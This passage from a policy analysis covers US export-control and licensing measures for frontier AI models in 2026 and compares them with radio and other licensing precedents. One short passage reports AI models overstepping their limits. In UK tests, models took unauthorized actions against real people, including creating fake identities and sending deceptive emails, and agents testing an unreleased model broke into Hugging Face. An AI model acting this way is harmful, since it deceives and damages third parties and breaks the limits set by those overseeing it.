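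Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter didn't describe the evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller account, summarized in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted company had shown that Fable could help operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

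Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that all could write the same exploit. If so, keeping Fable from foreigners did little to keep this ability from China. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its claim is specific enough that outsiders with access to the Amazon report could check it. The government has published nothing comparable to support its view.

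### Why treating access as an export was new

The Commerce Department treated using Fable over the internet as an export of the model, even though users receive only answers and the weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this position novel. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, the department's export bureau had said that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. The House had also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

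The restriction on foreigners inside the United States relied on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question releases the technology behind the answer. Commerce might reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. But the rules expressly exclude object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

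Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build attack software might itself be controlled technology. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop them, which the two sides disputed.

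The letter also cited a rule on military intelligence users in particular countries, but it cut off access for foreigners from every country. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the suit. The court may now have nothing to decide, which would leave the department free to use the same legal theory again.

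### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex and to its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance national security capabilities, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. A licensing agency might attach similar conditions, but its conditions would normally come from a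 public rule, so other developers could see what they would have to do.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month and planned to release it to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model that day only to a small group of partners. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said this shouldn't become the normal process because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

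Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary to CNBC, and Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) indicates that the talks affected more than the release date.

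The White House denied approving the release. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. This is legally correct, since no statute barred OpenAI from opening GPT-5.6 to all Americans on 26 June. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't follow the order's process.

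These two cases differ legally. The letter to Anthropic imposed an actual license requirement, though only for access by foreigners. GPT-5.6 is a case of de facto licensing, in which a company waits for approval it doesn't legally need, because it fears what may happen otherwise. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes this argument, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favors light regulation, has used the same term.

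### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. An official told Axios that the materials being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the final version with a larger group of invited companies.

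Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several offices conduct the review. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it, and limit its own employees' access.

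With the limit on employees, the review could slow development much more than a simple 30-day wait would, because a developer that uses each new model to help build the next one would lose some of that help. However, the limit covers internal use, which most proposals for release licenses leave out.

In September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the government's AI testing framework, its legal basis and a list of participating companies. The first 132 pages the group received were almost completely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November, the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

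Some secrecy is reasonable. If the exact hacking tests were public, a developer could train its model to pass them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. Neither reason applies to the definition of a covered model, the deadline for a decision or the process for challenging that decision.

### The November rule on chips

In November the same bureau published a rule that comes closer to a license on compute. Chinese companies that can't import advanced American chips have been able to rent time on them abroad. The rule requires exporters to get a license to ship such chips anywhere if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the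 limit applies across linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work among them.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed and the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the limit. At the chip speed assumed earlier, they would take about ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers rentals far smaller than a frontier training run needs. Its purpose is to keep computing power from particular customers, and it doesn't require an American company to get permission to train a model in the United States.

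The rule's legal basis is also more conventional than the June letter's. The department treats the chips as the export and makes the license depend on who will use them, so it doesn't have to argue that renting a computer is an export. The rule also sets a public numerical limit. It took effect on 19 November, but the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, and data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

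The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). So the administration can write a general rule when it wants to, although chips are easier to define than dangerous capabilities. The rule also deleted the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created and Trump's officials had never enforced. The government gave up its clearest published basis for controlling weights five months after it had restricted two entire models by private letter.

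### The parallel with Hoover

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law, which was written for goods and technical know-how, to take a chatbot off the market. Herbert Hoover also stretched an old law to control who could enter a new industry when he was Commerce Secretary. He rationed broadcasting under the Radio Act of 1912, which was written for ships and telegraph messages. Both secretaries relied on companies that preferred cooperation to a lawsuit. Hoover's system lasted until Zenith defied it and won in court, which no AI developer has yet done.

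Hoover and Lutnick had almost opposite legal problems. Congress had clearly put radio transmitters under Hoover's department but gave him no power to refuse a license. Lutnick had broad power to refuse export licenses, but it was doubtful that using a model counted as exporting it. A court could have ruled that ordinary use was not an export and still let the department control weights sent abroad, whereas the ruling for Zenith left Hoover with almost no authority.

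Hoover was also much more open. He held annual conferences with the industry, refused licenses because of interference that any listener could hear, and publicly asked Congress for a proper statute. The 2026 framework is secret, and the order that created it disclaims licensing. Hoover's department also showed favoritism, giving the clearer channels to large companies, but a rejected applicant at least knew which stations had them.

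The parties that gained were different too. When Hoover stopped issuing licenses, existing stations were protected from newcomers. In 2026 the restrictions fell on two of the leading developers, while their competitors kept selling. If a court struck down the government's control of AI releases, models would not start interfering with one another as radio stations did in 1926, so Congress would have less visible pressure to act unless someone used a newly released model to cause serious harm.

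### Evidence on favoritism

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the June letter arrived. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one version of this label was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, issued under a different law.

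This history and some later events make the June letter look suspicious. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. Ten days after the letter, OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model that rivaled Mythos and met little political pushback, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

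But OpenAI was working with security companies and researchers, while Fable was on sale to the public, so the two releases were not equally risky. The government also restricted OpenAI's flagship only two weeks after Anthropic's, and lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, which is hard to explain if it simply wanted to punish the company. Kessler denied that the letter was "based on a phone call" and said it followed an evaluation of the risks. With two companies and no published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether it treated them alike. This is a serious fault in the process, because even an honest official can't disprove a charge of favoritism.

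Another worry is that the process favors large companies in general. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big developers have read the rules and open-source developers mostly haven't. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some open-weight developers fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Others think the exemption helps them because they can release without waiting. Both effects are plausible, and sales figures that could distinguish them would take more than a few months to accumulate.

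### Evidence on speed and safety

Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days later than OpenAI had planned. Both delays are shorter than the 30-day review and much shorter than the 20 months that AT&T waited in the 1970s for permission to test mobile phones. But they are probably a poor guide to a permanent system, because cabinet secretaries were personally handling two famous cases and the department had skipped the consultation that slows ordinary export licenses. An agency with a queue of applicants and a duty to give reasons would take longer over each application.

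The effect on safety is much harder to measure. Anthropic's new filter stopped a specific technique, but if eight other models could do the same thing, it may have prevented very little harm. According to Anthropic, CAISI's testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong both before and after the change. The administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*), so outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' accounts.

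Cleared models could still behave badly. In tests in July, the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6. They included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had connected the models to the internet and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary users wouldn't have faced the same risk.

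The more informative incidents happened before models were released. OpenAI traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to agents that had been testing an unreleased model since early May. A license that applies only to releases would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

The lack of a catastrophe since June is also weak evidence about the level of risk. Even if the risk were 10% a year, the chance of getting through six months without one would be about 95%.

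### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties have objected to regulation by private letter but don't agree on a replacement. The bipartisan Frontier Act would put civilian officials in charge of overseeing frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that this work belongs in an agency that people can see and question, rather than in the national security apparatus. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to set rules for dangerous models and for the government's power over them. The center wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto.

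Anthropic's position is fairly close to this. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. The company has an obvious interest in replacing the process that took its models offline, but it already supported a power to block releases before they went offline.

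Other proposals cover parts of the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a civil rights bill that would require evaluations before deployment and a draft bill on transparency and security testing. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would give the Commerce Department the clearer authority over remote access that it lacked in June.

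None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control, and President Trump could still veto them.

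## A comparison of license designs for compute, models and developers

An AI licensing bill has to specify what the license covers, which could be the chips and data centers that produce a model, the training run, the model's release, or the company responsible for all of them. Radio law has a rough counterpart to each.

### What a license could cover

Chips and data centers correspond to transmitters and their sites. Officials can count and visit them. The export rule of November 2026 licenses chips according to who will use them. *Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for government approval of frontier models, would also certify data centers by how strong an attacker they could keep out, and developers could train their most capable models only at the most secure sites. This would make theft harder, although the proposal cites RAND research suggesting that even heavy spending may not stop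 the best-equipped states. Officials would also learn very little about the model from the certification, since a secure data center can produce a dangerous one.

A license to train a model resembles a permit to build a radio station, and a license to release the model resembles the station's license to broadcast.

The closest counterpart to a developer's license is the radio operator's license. A 1910 law required ocean steamers with radio to carry a skilled operator, and the Commerce Department examined the candidates. Galbi reports that it licensed 27,211 operators in 1932. These licenses certified the person, while a separate license covered the station. Similarly, a developer's license would certify a company's security, staff and testing. The company wouldn't have to apply again for every model, which is an advantage when leading developers release new ones every few months, but a competent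 company can still build a dangerous model.

Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either the activity or the company, but don't choose between the two. A mixture seems sensible. Officials could check a company's security and staffing every year or two, while each model needs a test for dangerous abilities before its release.

### Permission to train and permission to release

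A 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues would require a license to deploy a frontier model widely and possibly another to develop one. To get and keep the deployment license, a developer would have to show that it met a set of safety standards, much as a drug company has to test a drug before selling it. The development license might require the developer to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

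They wanted to start before release because thieves can steal an unreleased model and because developers often use new models internally first. Some models may never go on sale, for instance if a company uses one to invent products and sells those instead. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026, by agents that had been testing an unreleased model, supports the case for starting before release.

Few industries need permission to do research, but there are precedents. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to fly. Most laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

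In 2023 the same group thought licensing the models of the time might burden developers more than the risks justified. They would reserve licenses for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that weaker rules couldn't control, and they wanted good tests and expert officials in place before licensing began. The hacking abilities of the 2026 models make the condition of large-scale harm easier to meet. It is hard to tell whether the tests are good enough while the government keeps them secret.

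A new radio station also needs permission twice, but the difficult decision comes first. Under the Communications Act, the FCC decides whether a station would serve the public interest before it grants a permit to build it. Once the owner has built what the permit describes, the FCC must issue the license unless it has learned of a new reason to refuse. This protects the owner from paying for a station that can never go on the air.

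With AI, the difficult decision would have to come second, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer might spend $140 million on computing, the rough figure given earlier for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and then fail the test. Officials would know how much it had spent and might find it hard to refuse a license.

*Certified Safe* tries to reduce this problem by settling the requirements while the model is still in training. It borrows from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, and gives the job to an imaginary agency in the Department of Energy. The process has five stages:

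1. **Planning.** The developer reports how much compute it intends to use. Below 10²⁶ operations, it normally needs no further permission.
2. **Before training.** The developer submits the model's design, a training schedule, its safety and security plans, and forecasts of what the model will be able to do at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks all this, and training can't start without authorization.
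3. **Training.** The developer tests partly trained versions against its forecasts. If a model matched the best in the world a third of the way through, the board could order a pause. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on what the finished model must satisfy and which experiments will show it.
4. **Testing.** The developer runs the experiments. Officials get full access to the model and repeat a sample of them, ideally without telling the developer which ones.
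5. **After release.** The approval says where and how the developer may offer the model, and both sides keep watching for problems.

The forecasts are the best-designed part of the plan because developers have a reason to make them accurate. A developer that overestimates its model's abilities has to pay for security it doesn't need, while one that underestimates them risks a pause. But the proposal concedes that current methods can miss abilities that appear suddenly, which are the ones officials are least likely to be prepared for.

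The proposal's comparison with aircraft certification is too favorable to AI licensing. The FAA works from a detailed code, with requirements such as emergency lights that stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. For the Airbus A380, it added 32 special conditions. An AI agency would start without a code, so nearly every requirement would be a special condition. The proposal also praises the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the 2018 and 2019 crashes abroad that killed 346 people on Boeing's 737 MAX, a plane the FAA had certified.

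### Caps, standards and resale

A cap on the number of license holders is the feature of radio licensing that suits AI least, because models don't interfere with each other as radio signals do. A small number of developers might be easier to supervise and to protect from spies, but strict security conditions would achieve much of this without a cap. A cap would also make each license valuable enough for companies to fight over. Even without a cap, Anderljung and colleagues expect regulation to favor incumbents unless its designers work against this. They suggest subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before officials can take jobs with companies they regulated.

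AI licensing shouldn't adopt the public-interest standard either. The Federal Radio Commission had more applicants than frequencies, so it needed a way to compare applicants. An AI agency only has to decide whether each model passes. Courts would probably also object to such a vague test if they treated models as speech.

*Certified Safe* would replace the public-interest standard with requirements that a developer can demonstrate by experiment and that are as specific and complete as possible. These two goals conflict, because a precise list leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. *Certified Safe* warns that such a list can create "an illusion of safety assurance" and suggests relying more on broad principles at first, which would bring back some of the discretion that made the public-interest standard a problem. The FAA's special conditions are a reasonable compromise, because officials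 can add a requirement when a design has a new feature but must write it down before they judge the results.

Whether license holders should be able to sell their licenses depends on the cap. In the 1920s a newcomer who couldn't get a frequency from the government could buy a station that had one. Guatemala went much further in 1996 by creating frequency rights that holders could sell, lease or divide. By mid-2001, according to Galbi, the government had issued about 5,000 of these rights to more than 1,000 holders. Holders had transferred about 26% of them, and banks accepted them as security for loans. Mobile subscriptions rose from 0.6% of the population at the end of 1997 to about 9.5% four years later, although mobile phones were spreading quickly in many countries.

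Resale helps newcomers in radio because frequencies are limited and someone else usually holds the one they want. If there is no cap on AI licenses, a newcomer can apply for one instead of buying it from a holder. Unrestricted resale could also do harm, since a company that bought a licensed developer might dismiss its security staff. An AI license should therefore pass to a new owner only after the agency has checked that the owner meets the same conditions.

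### Renewal and deadlines

In 2002 American radio licenses ran for nine years on average, about ten times as long as in 1932. Galbi calculates that the number of licenses had grown about fifty-fold, while the staff who handled them had only tripled. Longer terms and the removal of some license requirements made it possible for so few staff to handle so many licenses.

An eight-year license, like a broadcaster's, would outlast most AI models and be too rigid, because a model can become more dangerous after its release as people find ways to get more out of it. Anderljung and colleagues would have developers repeat their risk assessments whenever important new information appears. The FAA can act on such information, as it did in 2024 when it grounded one version of the 737 MAX until inspectors had checked the planes. An AI agency could similarly suspend a model that runs on its developer's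 computers, but it couldn't suspend published weights.

Fixed renewal dates make more sense for companies, whose security can slip over time. However, the need to renew made broadcasters anxious to please the FCC. To avoid this, the law could require the licensing agency to renew a developer's license unless the company had broken a condition on a published list.

The FCC's record on deadlines is discouraging, since it took 20 months to allow a trial of mobile phones. Drug law is a better model. Congress first required proof of a new drug's safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. According to *Certified Safe*, that law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject a drug, and amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days.

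Legislators also have to decide what happens if the agency misses the deadline. If applications are then approved automatically, an overworked agency will let untested models through, but if they are refused automatically, the deadline doesn't help the developer. One solution is to make the rule depend on whether the release can be reversed. A model that stays on the developer's computers could be approved automatically at the deadline, because the agency could still order the company to switch it off. Publishing the weights would need explicit approval, and the developer could go to court if the agency didn't answer in time.

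### Certified devices and unlicensed bands

The FCC could certify the design of Tickle Me Elmo once because every toy gave off much the same signal. Copies of an AI model are even more alike, so people who use a model that has passed its tests shouldn't need a license. In his Brookings commentary, Wheeler praises this type of standard because it limits a product's effects and leaves the design to the maker.

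Equipment certification therefore transfers fairly well to models that developers run themselves. It also suits data centers, because one inspection could clear a site for many training runs. But a good test result is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a toy, because an engineer can measure the toy's signal directly, while the model's behavior depends on what people ask it to do. Certification works less well for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them and may remove the safeguards that officials tested.

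The FCC has also exempted many radio users from individual licensing. Galbi traces this to 1938, when it let people operate low-power devices without individual licenses. In 1983 it dropped individual licenses for citizens band radio and radio control, which together had about six million licenses. In 1996 it did the same for radios that ships and aircraft carried voluntarily.

A compute threshold similarly exempts small training runs, and this exemption is probably the most useful feature AI licensing could take from radio. It spares newcomers from licensing until they can afford it and lets officials concentrate on a few models.

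But a limit on transmitter power is more reliable than a limit on training compute. A weak transmitter reaches only a short distance, and better receivers don't make it more harmful, whereas better algorithms make a small training run more capable. Radio regulators could therefore relax their rules as equipment improved, while an AI agency might have to lower its threshold and require more developers to get licenses.

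### Agreements between countries

Governments coordinate frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union. They have an obvious reason to cooperate, because strong signals cross borders and can interfere with reception on both sides. They have a weaker reason to cooperate on AI, because a country whose developers publish a powerful model gains influence, while much of the harm may occur elsewhere.

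Scholars have mostly used nuclear weapons as a precedent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from them. Many discuss an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, but most of these express doubt that a direct copy would work. Software is harder to track than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is.

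Several of the works propose monitoring advanced chips instead, much as inspectors monitor uranium. One argues that checking compliance could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms treaties if governments prepared the methods in advance. However, chips are easier to hide because they aren't radioactive, and the nuclear field has no equivalent of publishing a model's weights.

The terms of an agreement matter as much as the inspections. According to one account that Hatz covers, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China might likewise reject a licensing system that the United States wrote to protect its own lead.

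### Pirate stations and copied weights

Radio officials have always been able to check compliance simply by listening. In 1932 they took 66,895 measurements of broadcasters' frequencies and found 491 of the 625 stations off their assigned frequency, according to Galbi. They also carried out nearly two inspections per station. They mostly responded to violations with technical advice, and their annual reports don't mention any fines.

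An unlicensed station is also fairly easy to find, because inspectors can pick up the same signal as listeners. Wheeler writes in his Brookings commentary that the FCC searches for pirate stations with vehicles that detect the direction of a signal. While he was chairman, it found a station in the attic of a Brooklyn tenement, where an ordinary laptop fed a transmitter that anyone could buy. The FCC reported shutting down more than 180 pirate stations in 2000, but its field offices issued only 24 formal notices for unlicensed or unauthorized operation that year, so most of the owners presumably stopped after an informal warning.

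Unlike a pirate radio station, a copied model running in a private building sends out no signal that would reveal it. If the police seize the computer, other copies still work. A pirate station also covers only a neighborhood, whereas a copy of a model is as capable as the original.

Wheeler compares open-weight models to pirate stations because both are weaker than their licensed rivals but good enough for many purposes. Some open-weight models are now closer to their rivals in quality than this comparison suggests. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the open-weight models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as highly competitive.

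A license that covered only closed models would delay the spread of a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model caught up. Even a short delay could be worthwhile if software companies used the time to fix flaws in their software. Open-weight models are a much bigger problem for licensing than pirate radio stations were, because pirate stations don't catch up with licensed ones in transmitting power.

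Officials can best enforce a license before publication, while a developer they can find still holds the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right points in the supply chain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the export rule of January 2025 covered some closed weights but exempted published ones. So a developer could escape the rule by publishing its weights.

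An article in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their customers are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. A license to publish would cover domestic misuse and avoid the customer checks, because officials would decide once whether everybody could have the weights. But it would restrict a model that was refused a license more harshly than export controls would, and it wouldn't bind DeepSeek or other foreign developers.

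After a model's weights are published, hardware is the main thing officials can still watch. Wheeler quotes a leaked Google message from the early debate that described one person adapting a model in an evening on "a beefy laptop". The strongest open-weight models now need far more than a laptop, so many users rent chips from cloud companies, which could look for signs of misuse. Such monitoring will become less useful if equally capable models can run on ordinary computers.

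### Compute thresholds in numbers

How much work a license would create depends largely on where the threshold is set. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would pass two thresholds now in law. The table gives the middle forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. Each figure is a running total that includes earlier years.

| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ operations (European Union) | Above 10²⁶ operations (California and New York) |
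|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

On the middle forecasts, about 17 models would pass 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and 34 in 2028. If each review took 30 days, an agency would have about three under way at any time in 2028. That is manageable, but the load would keep growing. With a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, there would be 48 new models in 2028.

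To make these forecasts, Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small runs based on past patterns. When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the actual counts fell within their ranges, but this is a weak test because they had built the method using data from the same years. The forecasts also include models that developers release only in other countries, which an American agency wouldn't review.

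They also tested a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028 on the middle forecasts, with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35. An agency could plan its staffing around such a steady number.

A moving threshold would let models escape review as the frontier advanced. The compute behind leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so after about 18 months a new model as large as today's biggest would fall below the threshold, though it would be just as able to help someone make a weapon. Developers might also not know whether they needed a license, since rivals can keep the size of their training runs secret. An agency could get around the first problem by using the moving threshold for full reviews and requiring a short test for known dangers on models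 just below it.

A more serious problem is that developers can get more ability out of the same training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated the savings from several common methods:

- Using an existing model to help train a new one can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times.
- Enlarging an existing model, instead of starting again, can save 20% to 76%.
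- Letting a model do 100 to 1,000 times more computing for each answer can replace about 100 times as much training.

With a tenfold saving, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations could produce a model as good as one that took 2 × 10²⁶, while staying well below the thresholds in California and New York. Extra computing for each answer would be expensive for a service with a billion users, but an attacker who needs only a few good answers could afford it. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. They recommend adjusting a model's compute total to account for such methods and including heavy fine-tuning, which California and New York already count.

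Developers can fall below a threshold without trying to evade the law, because they use these methods to save money anyway. *Certified Safe* notes that Gopher, the best model of 2021 on a common knowledge test, had 280 billion weights, and that a model with only 7 billion outperformed it two years later. Chatham House points out that DeepSeek built competitive models despite limits on its chips.

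A compute threshold is therefore a good way to decide who must report and take a first test, but staying below it is not good evidence that a model is safe. *Certified Safe* proposes letting officials investigate models below the threshold if they have unusual designs or abilities. This would close some gaps, but it would also let officials choose whom to investigate, so the law would need to define "unusual".

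### Conditions for other precedents

Radio and the internet are only two of the possible models. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2024) considered four technologies and asked when the rules for each would suit AI.

- **Nuclear technology** is a useful precedent if AI could cause serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that officials can monitor. An international body like the IAEA might then work.
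- **The internet** is a useful precedent if AI poses minimal risks. Governments could then leave most decisions to private groups that set technical standards.
- **Genetic engineering** may be the better precedent if AI is dangerous but easy to develop. In the 1970s scientists paused certain DNA experiments, agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, and then resumed work.
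- **Encryption** is a warning about strict controls in that same situation. American export limits slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway. American software companies lost sales, and the weak versions made for export left security holes that lasted for years.

Training a frontier model in 2026 fits the nuclear conditions fairly well, because it takes a lot of money and many chips. There is less agreement about the danger. Vermeer thought in 2024 that accounts of an AI catastrophe lacked the detail that had made nuclear war such a persuasive threat. The hacking abilities of the 2026 models have made part of the danger more concrete, but not the more extreme scenarios.

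Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who has them, and running the model costs far less than training it. The same model can therefore fit the nuclear precedent during training and the encryption precedent a few months later. This favors licensing training and publication over trying to license everyone who has a copy.

Genetic engineering is a less promising guide to what to do after that. The 1970s pause worked because a small group of researchers broadly agreed on the risks. AI developers, by contrast, are competing for large profits, and Vermeer notes that many people who called for a pause in AI research in 2023 ignored it themselves.

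### Features of radio licensing and whether they transfer

The verdicts below apply to licensing frontier models. Some would change if, for example, a small training run could produce a model as dangerous as the largest models.

| Feature | Does it transfer? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on license holders | No | Models don't interfere with each other, and a cap would protect incumbents |
| Public-interest standard | No | Officials don't need to rank applicants, and published tests leave less room for favoritism |
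| Construction permit, then station license | Yes, with the harder decision second | Nobody can test a model before training |
| Long license with regular renewal | For developers only, with a shorter term | Models change quickly, so new evidence should prompt a review |
| Resale | Only with the agency's approval | Without a cap, newcomers can apply for their own license |
| Deadlines for decisions | Yes, but drug law is a better model than radio | A delay of a few months can cost a developer its lead |
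| Equipment certification | Yes for data centers and hosted models, partly for open-weight models | Users can retrain published weights |
| Unlicensed low-power bands | Yes, as a compute threshold that officials update | Small developers avoid the cost, but compute is a less reliable limit than radio power |
| International coordination | Only in part | Countries share the harm from interference more evenly than the harm from AI |
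| Enforcement by listening for signals | No | Copied weights give off no signal, so officials have to act before publication or monitor chips |
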